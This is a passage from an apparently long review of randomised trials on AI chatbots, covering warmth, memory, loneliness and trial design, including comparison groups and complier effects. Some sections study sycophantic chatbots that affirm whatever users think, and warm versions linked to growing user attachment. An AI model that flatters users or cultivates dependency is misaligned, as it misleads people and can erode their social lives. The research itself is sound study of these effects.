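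A trial with only two versions could have missed the pattern. In an invented example, people rate the ordinary model 62 for engagement, the moderately warm version 66 and the warmest version 62. A company that tested only the ordinary and warmest versions would find no difference and conclude that warmth doesn't matter. A trial needs at least three levels of warmth to detect a curve, and more to describe its shape.

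Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at a λ of 0.28. That is on the rising part of the curve, where a slightly warmer assistant would be more appealing. The models got warmer by about one point a year on the ten-point scale.

Outcomes can respond differently to the same dose. Participants' belief that AI systems really are conscious rose roughly linearly with λ, so the warmest version raised it most, even though people liked that version less than the moderate one.

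### What changed over 20 sessions

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions had risen by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people liking the cold versions more.

Kirk and colleagues call the decline habituation, meaning that a pleasure weakens with repetition. The shrinking gap is strong evidence that the advantage of warmth wears off, because both groups went through the same weeks. Each group's separate trend is weaker evidence, because tiredness with the study could have lowered everybody's ratings. If it lowered them by 0.1 points a session, enjoyment of the warm versions would have declined by only 0.07 points, and enjoyment of the cold ones would have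 grown by 0.29.

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Each Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a measure the researchers call separation distress. Over the month, it was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every condition, by 1.9 points a week on average, and a little faster with warmer versions. Participants also felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and this feeling declined faster with the warmer versions.

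Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern as a split between liking and wanting, which addiction researchers use to explain why people pursue things they no longer much enjoy. That may be right, but the rise in separation distress came mainly in the last week. On the first three Fridays the conversations were stopping for the weekend, and on the fourth they were stopping for good, so the same statement meant something different. Some participants may also have been sorry that a month of easy paid work was ending. These explanations apply to every version of the chatbot, so they explain the general rise better than the small extra rise with warmth.

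The researchers also sorted participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. In 23.4% of people, distress rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 20 given a warm version instead of a cold one. "Dependency" is too strong a label for many of these people. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while their distress rose from 10 to 15 would fit the pattern, and some people would fit it by chance because ratings fluctuate. The difference between the randomised groups, about five people in a hundred, is more informative than the 23.4%.

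### Saying goodbye

Ratings of sadness depend on how people choose to describe themselves, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural measure. After finishing everything else, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the month-long trial 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% in the one-session trial. The month-long participants who said goodbye had reported more separation distress than those who left, averaging 65.6 compared with 35.9.

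The test has the advantage that people have to give something up, but it is less clear what a goodbye means. Many people are polite to machines, and some may have been curious about how the chatbot would respond. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version but also fairly common with the coldest, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. People who said goodbye to the coldest version seem unlikely to have been especially attached to it. Of this group, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other levels.

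A more direct test of wanting would be to leave the chatbot available after the payments stopped and record who came back. It would also help answer Kirk and colleagues' question of whether real users would stay with a more functional model without being paid.

### Why one session would have misled

A company that tested warmth in a single session would have seen the 11-point advantage in engagement but missed that most of it later disappeared. It would also have overestimated how much emotional conversation increases engagement. After the first session, people who talked about personal matters rated the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than those who debated policy did, but over the whole month the difference was about half a point and not statistically significant.

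The same company would have missed the signs of attachment. In the one-session trial, warmth had no detectable effect on saying goodbye or on whether people expected, a month later, to turn to AI for company or emotional support. After 20 sessions, the warm versions had raised that expectation by 5.8 points out of 100. A short trial would therefore have overstated how enjoyable warmth is and understated its consequences.

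This matters in practice because companies commonly train their models on people's preferences between replies in single conversations. Kirk and colleagues argue that this rewards the behaviour whose appeal fades. Their data on engagement and likeability support the argument, but people's judgements of how helpful the warm and cold versions were did not diverge over the month.

### Emotional health after a month

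The trial measured general wellbeing, loneliness, social connectedness, and symptoms of depression and anxiety at the start and the end. Because the scores overlapped a good deal, Kirk and colleagues combined them into an emotional health score, which mostly reflects wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and a social health score, which mostly reflects loneliness and connectedness.

Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05). In the first version of the paper, the direct comparison of warm with cold chatbots gave −0.02 SD (−0.10 to 0.06) for emotional health and 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13) for social health. A month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one is therefore unlikely to change average emotional health by more than about 0.1 SD in either direction. Half the participants were debating policy, so the effect could be somewhat larger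 in the other half.

Warmth didn't change people's wellbeing. This null result is more informative than most because people clearly noticed the difference between the versions, nearly all of them received their assigned dose, and warmth did change how they felt about the chatbot. But as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, every group had a chatbot, so the result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became slightly less lonely without AI.

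The effect of topic is less clear. In the first version of the paper, people assigned emotional topics finished the month with emotional health 0.09 SD worse than people assigned political ones. To find out whether emotional conversation was harmful or political debate was beneficial, the researchers compared both groups with people in the one-session trial. The emotional group did no better or worse than those people, while the political group did 0.16 SD better (interval 0.08 to 0.25).

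The revised version gives the political group's gain as 0.09 SD but prints the same interval, 0.08 to 0.25. Such an interval should be centred on its estimate, but the midpoint of this one is about 0.16, so it appears to be left over from the earlier analysis. The size of the gain is uncertain until the researchers correct this. The gain also depends on comparing two sets of volunteers, so it is weak evidence that arguing with a chatbot about politics improves mood.

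### How close this was to ordinary use

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91.2% stayed to the end of the trial, and dropout did not differ detectably between the randomised groups. This makes comparisons between the groups more reliable, but the high retention also reflects strict attendance rules. The researchers allowed one missed session a week, and 78.6% of people missed none. Participants had to come back the next day even if they found the assistant cloying, whereas an ordinary user would close it, switch to another one or change its settings. The trial therefore can't show whether warmth makes people use an assistant more.

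The menus were broader than the assigned topics in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but they still excluded most of what people do with an assistant, such as working on their own spreadsheets or half-written letters. The emotional topics were closer to what many participants already did. In the survey before the trial, 33% said they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly with general-purpose assistants, although only 4% did so daily.

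Llama-3.1-70B is an old model by current standards, and participants typed to it on a research website. A more capable assistant might give better advice, which could make regular personal conversations more beneficial. It might also be better company, so its appeal might fade more slowly. The trial can't show which of these would matter more. The finding most likely to carry over is that first impressions of a chatbot's manner are a poor guide to later ones, though four weeks is too short to show where people's feelings settle.

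### A second test of memory

Kirk and colleagues found that memory had little effect, though it seems like an obvious way to make a chatbot more like a friend. It didn't change the chatbot's appeal or participants' emotional or social health. People with the memory version did see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by 3 points out of 100.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Google DeepMind that mainly studied memory and other personal information. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, with an assigned topic such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot had no memory of earlier days, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire that every participant had filled in beforehand.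 Of the 1,107 people who began, 999 finished, and the researchers analysed data from 992 of them.

People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Average closeness was 4.18 points with memory and 4.16 without it. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session in all three groups, and memory did not detectably speed up the rise. Memory also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test of over-reliance.

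The trial could have missed a modest effect. Akbulut and colleagues planned for about 380 people per group, enough to detect differences of 0.30 SD, but ended up with about 330. From their published figures, the 95% interval for the effect of memory on average closeness runs from about −0.23 to 0.28 points. The upper end is nearly as large as the rise in closeness over two sessions. Familiarity may not be the only cause of that rise, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot and the topic changed each day.

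The effect of memory on disclosure is less clear. Participants reported equally deep and intimate conversations with and without it, but the number of pieces of personal information in their messages grew faster in the memory group. This analysis was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, and the difference in average counts (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed significance. It is still a good reason to analyse people's messages as well as survey them, since they may not notice that they are sharing more.

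A small observational study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), had suggested a larger role for memory. It followed 24 students through ten short conversations with a voice chatbot. When students rated the chatbot's memory higher, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing things in the next session. But every student had the same memory system, so the ratings reflected impressions of it. One of the two questions behind the rating was whether the chatbot "understands me", which students might agree with simply because the conversations were going well. Students who had enjoyed earlier sessions more did go on to rate its memory higher. Randomly switching memory on or off avoids this problem.

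Even then, the groups must differ only in memory. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, when its memory was still empty. The researchers say this was probably because the personalised chatbots had extra instructions on how to tailor their replies. Every later session used those instructions too, so the trial tested memory and instructions together. A control group with the same instructions and an empty memory would have separated their effects.

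## Four experiments with different comparison groups

Neither the MIT and OpenAI trial nor the UK AI Security Institute trial had a comparison group without a chatbot. Researchers who include such a group have to decide what its members will do instead. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) warn in *The selection and design of control conditions for randomized controlled trials* that a trial's results can depend as much on this decision as on the treatment.

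Four experiments on chatbots and social life used comparison groups ranging from 15 minutes of doing nothing to two weeks of texting a fellow student. Three of them mainly tested companion chatbots, so their effect sizes may not carry over to assistants, but choosing a comparison group is also difficult in trials of assistants.

### Nothing, videos or another person

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, recruited 601 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and split them into groups for a 15-minute session. One group chatted with Jessie, an upbeat companion the researchers had built on a version of GPT-3. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. The other groups chatted with another participant, watched whatever they liked on YouTube, or sat alone without any device. Everyone rated their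 current loneliness on 100-point scales just before and after the session.

Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with a person and 3.1 with YouTube, and it rose by 4.9 among people who did nothing. The published averages and test statistics are enough to work out how the chatbot did against each alternative:

| Chatbot compared with | Extra fall in loneliness (points) | 95% confidence interval |
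|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 11.7 | 6.8 to 16.5 |
| Watching YouTube | 3.7 | −1.0 to 8.4 |
| Chatting with a person | −0.4 | −7.0 to 6.3 |

The same 15 minutes with the same chatbot were much better than sitting idle, perhaps slightly better than YouTube, and about as good as time with a stranger. About two fifths of the advantage over sitting idle arose because the idle group felt worse afterward, and few people would choose to sit idle. The YouTube comparison is more useful because it accounts for the distraction of looking at a screen.

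The tie with human conversation is uncertain because the groups were small (54 and 46 people) and the interval is consistent with a person being anywhere from 7 points better to 6 points worse. De Freitas and colleagues also excluded about half of their participants, mostly over one confusing comprehension question, but they found the same pattern when they included them.

### A stranger who could become a friend

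A longer experiment found a clear difference between texting a chatbot and texting a person. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted Sam, a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, some texted another first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

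Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either Sam, the chatbot, or a peer, so the peer group did not chat more. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li and colleagues suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

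That explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomise how much support students gave. A fellow student also offers things that a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a study group. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) adds that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before texting, and that a third of the students in the peer group exchanged contact details at the end. The comparison therefore includes the meeting and the prospect of a friendship as well as the messages.

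This is not a defect in a pragmatic trial, because the prospect of friendship is part of what another person offers. It may also explain why the stranger did so much better here than in the 15-minute experiment. Both studies had a "human" comparison group, but in the 15-minute experiment the two people would probably never have contact again.

An explanatory trial would need to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the person behind them. De Freitas and colleagues came closer to this with the group that thought Jessie was human, since the same chatbot wrote the messages and only the belief differed. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points in that group and by 6.8 among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. However, the researchers analysed only the 32 people who believed Jessie was human. These people may have been more trusting or had better conversations, and they also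 started out lonelier, so their scores had more room to fall.

The analysis also has to allow for the pairing of participants. Both members of a pair share one conversation, and if it goes well, both may feel better. A hundred paired students therefore provide less independent evidence than a hundred students who each talk to a chatbot.

### Keeping the daily routine the same

The journal in Li and colleagues' experiment is an active control, a task that researchers give the comparison group so that its members also do something every day. Both groups then get the same reminders and the same attention from the researchers, and both describe something about their day.

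Loneliness fell by 2% both among students who texted Sam and in the journal group, which suggests that the chatbot itself added little or nothing. Without the journal group, the fall might have looked like a small benefit of texting Sam. The experiment had no group without a daily task, so it can't show whether both activities helped slightly or neither did. New students may become a little less lonely over two weeks anyway.

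In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) chose a control more similar to the chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing the *New York Times* word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Both activities are solitary, involve words on a screen, offer something new each day and reward people for coming back. The main remaining difference is that Replika holds a conversation.

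The researchers checked time-stamped screenshots from every participant and paid bonuses for regular use, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week. Among the 155 people who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire about people's relationships and daily lives. But with about 78 people per group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The trial makes a large effect of Replika on loneliness unlikely, but it could easily have missed an effect the size of the one Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

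Replika users and word-game players did differ on one measure. On days 7 and 14, Replika users agreed more that they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now" (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people. Chatting may have made people more sociable, or it may have left them wanting something that Replika does not provide. The questions don't distinguish between the two, and by day 21 there was no detectable difference.

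Giving the groups similar routines can also keep their dropout rates similar, which matters because unequal dropout undoes randomisation. Of the 28 people who left Guingrich and Graziano's trial, 12 had been chatting and 16 playing games. In a week-long experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked one group to chat with a new version of Jessie every day and the other only to rate its loneliness. The daily task took 19.8 minutes in the first group and 1.4 in the second, and the dropout rates were 23% and 14%. People who found Jessie boring could leave the first group, while similar people in the second group didn't have that reason to leave. De Freitas and colleagues got similar results when they matched the groups on demographics and when they included the dropouts. These checks help, but neither can fully replace the missing answers.

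An active control can have effects of its own. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, a review of pain research, warns that attention controls may contain unintended active ingredients, especially when researchers don't fully know how the treatment works. For example, many people swap their Wordle scores with friends and relatives. If the word games brought some players into contact with others, the trial would underestimate any benefit of Replika. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the people who answered a follow-up survey had carried on playing the games, while 22% had carried on using Replika.

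Guingrich and Graziano's control group, which played word games, also helped explain a correlation within the Replika group. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers suggest that chatbots affect people's relationships because people see them as human. But people who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games also reported a greater social effect from the games (0.33), so part of the Replika correlation probably reflects a general habit of giving high ratings.

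### Changing only one trait

Comparing versions of one model can hold nearly everything constant except the trait being studied. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm whatever its user thinks. The three-week trial had 1,364 US adults in four groups. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with one version of GPT-4o, and the fourth group had no chatbot. The sycophantic version supported the user's view, the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging version questioned the user's reasoning.

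People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people, so if affirmation had an effect, it was on how people felt about that time.

Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the result as harm from sycophancy, arguing that a chatbot that understands people without effort makes friends and family seem disappointing. But the result fits another explanation equally well. If people without a chatbot would also have scored 5.51, the sycophantic version had no effect and the neutral one made people more satisfied with their social lives, perhaps by helping them see a quarrel from the other side. Data from the group without a chatbot could have distinguished these explanations, but the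 researchers asked about social satisfaction in the surveys during the three weeks, and that group completed only the first and last questionnaires.

The neutral version also differed from an ordinary assistant. Language models tend to affirm people by default, so the researchers ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation. They also wrote the 16 conversation prompts around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support was most likely to matter. These choices make sense for testing whether affirmation has an effect, but switching an ordinary user from a standard assistant to a less flattering one would probably have a smaller effect.

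In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4: a caring companion, a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid emotional responses, or a chatbot that could only convert units, do arithmetic and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and by 2.1 with the assistant, but did not change significantly with the third chatbot. People also felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

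This is the most direct evidence in the four studies about a general-purpose assistant, and it shows a small, short-lived benefit. But the researchers had made their assistant unusually cold. Kirk and colleagues found that commercial models were growing warmer, so a typical assistant today might fall between the two.

### What participants expect

Expectations can affect the answers of both groups, because people who know they are in the comparison group may expect no effect or be annoyed to have missed out. A comparison group that does nothing or waits for access accounts for the passing of time and the effect of filling in questionnaires, but not for these expectations, as *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* explains. An active control accounts for them only if it raises the same expectations as the treatment, according to *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos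 in Psychology*.

Few studies allow a check on this, but De Freitas and colleagues asked participants before the 15 minutes began how lonely and how connected they expected to feel afterwards. On the combined scale, where 100 means definitely lonelier, people about to do nothing averaged 61, compared with 45 for those about to watch YouTube, 44 for those about to meet the chatbot, and 36 for those about to meet a person. Expectations could therefore explain part of the chatbot's large advantage over doing nothing. They can explain very little of any advantage over YouTube, because those two groups expected almost the same. This is a second reason to rely on the YouTube comparison, in which the chatbot's advantage was small and uncertain.

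People felt less lonely than they had predicted both after using the chatbot (34 instead of 44) and after watching YouTube (37 instead of 45), so expectations were not the whole explanation.

Guingrich and Graziano's word games and Li and colleagues' journal probably did not match their chatbots as well on how much participants expected to benefit. Few people would expect a crossword or one written sentence to make them less lonely, but a chatbot that behaves like a friend might seem promising. Higher expectations would have made the chatbots look better than they were, yet neither trial found that its chatbot reduced loneliness more than the control did. The mismatch therefore makes those null results more believable, though it would be a serious problem for a trial that found a benefit.

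Researchers can control expectations better when every group has a chatbot. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, participants did not know which version they had, and all three groups had signed up for the same kind of conversation. They could still form opinions once they started chatting, but those opinions result from the trait being tested. Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have a chatbot, so a trial that compares people with and without one has to measure expectations at the start and report how much they differed between groups.

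The questions can also reveal a study's purpose. Somebody who rates their loneliness before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can guess which answer the researchers hope for. To test whether the first questionnaire created the effect, De Freitas and colleagues asked 713 people about loneliness only after the conversation. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those given the chatbot limited to grammar and sums. So the first questionnaire had not created the effect, although a friendly chatbot may still lead people to answer more favourably.

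### Relief after a session and loneliness after weeks

De Freitas and colleagues reported that their chatbot reduced loneliness over one week, while Li and colleagues reported that theirs did not reduce it over two weeks. The timing of the questions explains most of this disagreement.

In the week-long experiment, the chatbot group's average loneliness score fell from 36.6 points before the daily session to 30.7 after it. The comparison group rated its loneliness once a day. De Freitas and colleagues compared those ratings with the chatbot group's ratings after each session and found the chatbot group less lonely. That difference includes the relief from a conversation that has just ended.

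If the chatbot had a lasting benefit, its users would start each session less lonely than the comparison group. The ratings show no sign of this. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 before sessions over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. Loneliness declined in both groups, but no faster with a chatbot. The published coefficients imply that the chatbot group's ratings before sessions fell by about 1.35 points a day and the comparison group's by 1.42. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that loneliness may have fallen in both groups because people found the daily questions caring.

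The relief from each conversation had therefore gone by the next day. The working paper's abstract said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". The abstract of the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026), more accurately describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

Conversations can relieve loneliness every day without the benefit growing over time. If a conversation lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for two hours, it lowers their average over 16 waking hours by only 0.75 points, and a questionnaire about how they usually feel might not detect that. For the benefit to grow, each conversation would have to change something that lasts, such as the number of people they can call or their confidence in approaching them. Texting a peer did this for the students who exchanged contact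 details.

Relieving loneliness might even reduce people's contact with others, if loneliness is what prompts them to seek company. Ibrahim and colleagues found some support for this in a separate experiment with 592 people. After a single conversation about a personal problem, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly than those with the neutral one that they had already talked the problem through enough (a difference of 0.26 SD). They also expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand. But in the three-week trial, the sycophantic version did not detectably reduce the time people spent with others.

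The opposite is also possible, since someone who feels calmer after chatting may be better company that evening or may finally send a difficult message. Students in Li and colleagues' trial reported less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. Two weeks may have been too short for better moods to lead to new friendships, although it was long enough for texting a peer to help.

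### What could explain the conflicting results

The timing of the questions explains more of the disagreement between results than the choice of comparison group does. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) reports from a seminar that, in later work by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling did. Li and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot and journaling. The comparison activity was similar in both cases, so it probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The obvious difference is that the first result concerns how people felt straight after a session and the second concerns how lonely they were after two weeks.

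The size of the effect a trial finds depends partly on its comparison group. *Impacts of digital third-wave interventions for adults on wellbeing*, a review of digital mental health programmes, found larger benefits in trials whose comparison groups did little or nothing. The benefits generally shrank after the programmes ended.

Differences in population are harder to rule out. According to Petrova, the students in Li and colleagues' trial were not very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. De Freitas and colleagues studied online workers whose average age was about 40, and Sasin reports that the lonelier participants benefited more. But lonelier people have more room to improve, and their scores tend to move towards the average in any study, so this result is convincing only if the gap between the chatbot and comparison groups also widens with loneliness.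 Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. None of the four experiments tested this possibility over several weeks in people who had few others to talk to.

The chatbots also differed, ranging from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and all are old by current standards. A better model might provide longer relief, but it seems less likely to give a student somebody to sit with at lunch by itself.

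Evidence about lasting effects on loneliness is also scarce in related fields. The review *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* pooled 44 effects from 14 randomised trials. Only one of these effects concerned loneliness, and 37 had no follow-up assessment.

### Choosing a comparison for an assistant

An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the best comparison is the one that serves a trial's main purpose, allowing for its limitations (Freedland, 2019, *The selection of comparators for randomized controlled trials of health-related behavioral interventions*). A university deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or a peer-texting scheme should compare those two. A company deciding how flattering its model should be needs to compare two versions that differ in flattery, and to include a group that doesn't use the model but answers the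 same questionnaires.

Choosing a single alternative is harder for an assistant that people use for many different tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a spreadsheet would otherwise do it alone, while someone who asks it about a baby's rash might otherwise phone their mother. Assigning everyone in the comparison group to word games would represent neither case. A pragmatic trial can leave the comparison group to its usual habits and record what people do, including whether they use an assistant anyway. But when both groups are free to choose their tools, they may differ little in how much they use an assistant, which makes an effect on loneliness harder to detect. Other trials have given the comparison group a shorter version of the same task, as Zhao and colleagues did with one day without AI, or put the group on a waiting list for the product.

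## The French trial: asking people to use a tool of their choice

In one of the largest trials in this field, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The people asked to chat ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than the others, and they ate dinner alone more often. The study included 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

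Nobody forced the first group to chat with an AI or stopped the second from doing so. The difference between the groups is therefore the effect of the request. Estimating the effect of talking to an AI requires another calculation and several assumptions, some of which are doubtful in this trial.

### Hypotheses in both directions

Fréget and colleagues registered their plan on 3 January 2026, about three weeks before the conversations were due to begin. The plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), sets out two pairs of opposing hypotheses, one about mood and one about social life. Talking about personal matters every day might help people put their worries into words and feel supported, or it might encourage them to ruminate on their problems. People who feel calmer might make more effort with friends, or the AI might become a convenient substitute for friends.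 The researchers also raised the possibility that an AI told about a quarrel might take the user's side and so strengthen the grievance.

The primary outcomes were life satisfaction, loneliness, and how happy and how depressed people had felt the day before. The trial measured loneliness with both the three-item UCLA scale (scored from 3 to 9) and a single rating from 0 to 10. The result for "depressive affect" comes from one question about the previous day, which covers much less than a symptom questionnaire such as the PHQ-9.

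Secondary outcomes included satisfaction with partners, family and friends. The researchers also asked how many times in the past seven days people had eaten lunch alone, eaten dinner alone and met friends or relatives from outside their household. These counts are useful because a month of thinking about one's feelings might change how someone answers a question about loneliness, but is less likely to change their memory of whether they ate alone.

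The plan was to recruit 10,000 people and keep 8,000. With 4,000 in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.06 SD. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has an SD of 2.5, a difference of 0.06 SD is 0.15 dinners a week, or one extra dinner alone every six or seven weeks.

Fréget and colleagues also corrected for testing many outcomes. They grouped the outcomes into three families (wellbeing, quality of relationships, and time with others) and adjusted the p-values within each family using the Romano–Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for correlations between outcomes. They asked everyone the baseline questions before assigning the groups, so adjusting for starting scores can't remove part of the effect. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, that adjustment could remove part of the effect on dependence.

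### What the results say about the hypotheses

The abstract describes the effects as consistently adverse across categories of outcome but doesn't give their size. In a trial of about 10,000 people, a difference of only 0.04 SD is statistically significant, so the effects could still be small.

The direction of the results is still informative, because on average the request did not produce the benefits that the support hypothesis predicts, and people did not see more of their friends. Zhao and colleagues' trial is consistent with this, since its participants became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI. The earlier null results for companion chatbots don't contradict the French finding, because trials with a few hundred people would usually miss an effect of 0.05 or 0.10 SD.

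It is harder to say whether rumination or substitution was responsible. Fréget told *Fortune* that a conversation may sometimes prolong rumination and leave someone less inclined to go out or call a friend. If so, low mood came first and led people to eat dinner alone. But people might equally have stayed in because the AI was company enough, and become lonelier as a result. Both explanations predict the same scores on day 28, and the trial took no measurements between the start and that day.

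Osmonbekov also reports that the chat group rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the comparison group did. This comparison isn't randomised, because only people who had personal conversations with an AI could rate them, and those in the comparison group had sought them out, perhaps in a bad week. According to the article, participants also thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but no registered question covers this.

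### Free choice of tool, but not of topic

Much of the design is pragmatic. According to the trial's *Questionnaire*, participants could use ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral's assistant or anything similar, and could make the conversation as short or as long as they liked. The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants completed only two surveys, which took about ten and five minutes, and people who had never used AI could take part after watching a short video. Most participants presumably chose a general-purpose assistant, so the results apply more directly to such assistants than results from Replika or a chatbot built to act like a friend.

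The trial's least pragmatic feature is its request that participants talk about their personal lives, such as their day, feelings, goals or worries, and try to do so every day. Estimates of how common such conversations are depend on how they are defined. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite, while *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* (Guyot, 2026) reports that nearly 15% of conversations concern life advice. Even at the higher figure, someone who had one ChatGPT conversation a day would have a personal one about once a week, whereas the French participants were asked to aim for seven.

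The comparison group's month was also not quite a usual one. The researchers told these participants to use AI as they normally would, but also to record each day whether they had talked to an AI about personal matters. Giving both groups a log was sensible, because any effect of keeping one should then be similar in both. But both groups got the same sample log, which showed someone who had had a personal conversation on 27 of 28 days. Participants in the comparison group could easily have taken that as normal, or as a suggestion.

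The order of the questions may matter too. In the first survey, people rated their lives and their loneliness before answering anything about AI. In the second, the AI questions came first, and only people who had used AI in the past four weeks saw the detailed ones, including one about how often they had turned to an AI for friendly conversation when nobody was available to talk. The request probably led more of the chat group to see that question just before rating their loneliness, which could have raised their ratings slightly. Putting the wellbeing questions first in both surveys would have avoided this.

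### From the effect of the request to the effect of use

An encouragement design randomly prompts some people to use something but leaves the choice to them. The prompt can be as weak as an email or as strong as a daily instruction. The registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), describes its prompt as a nudge, but asking people to do something 28 times is fairly strong encouragement. Participants earned the bonus by finishing the study and reporting how many days they had followed the request, regardless of the number.

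The primary estimand, the intention-to-treat effect, is a good measure of how people's loneliness would change if, say, a health service advised them to talk to an AI about their lives every day. But it understates the effect of the conversations on the people who have them, because some of the chat group ignored the request and some of the comparison group talked to an AI anyway.

The complier average causal effect corrects for this. It is the effect among people whose use changes because of their assignment. We can derive it by treating use as all or nothing for now and sorting people by what they would do in each group. The numbers below are invented.

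| | Share of people | Talks to an AI if asked | Talks to an AI if not asked | Effect of the request on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would do it anyway | 15% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Does it only if asked | 50% | Yes | No | 0.10 SD |
| Won't do it either way | 35% | No | No | 0 |

In the chat group, 65% of people talk to an AI, and in the comparison group 15% do. The 50-point difference is the share of people who do it only if asked, whom statisticians call compliers. The request changes nothing for anyone else, so its average effect on the whole group is half of 0.10 SD, or 0.05 SD. Researchers observe the 0.05 and the 50 points, and work backwards:

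complier average causal effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in uptake = 0.05 SD ÷ 0.50 = 0.10 SD

The researchers can't identify the compliers, and they don't need to. A person in the chat group who talks to an AI every day might be a complier or might have done so anyway. If the researchers compared only the people who chatted against the comparison group, they would mix compliers with people who would have chatted anyway, and bring back the self-selection that randomisation had removed.

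The division makes the estimated effect larger but adds no evidence. If the intention-to-treat effect is 0.05 SD with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09, the complier effect is 0.10 SD with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.18. The interval doubles in width along with the estimate. If the request raised uptake by only 10 points, the interval would be five times as wide as that. A trial with partial uptake therefore needs more participants.

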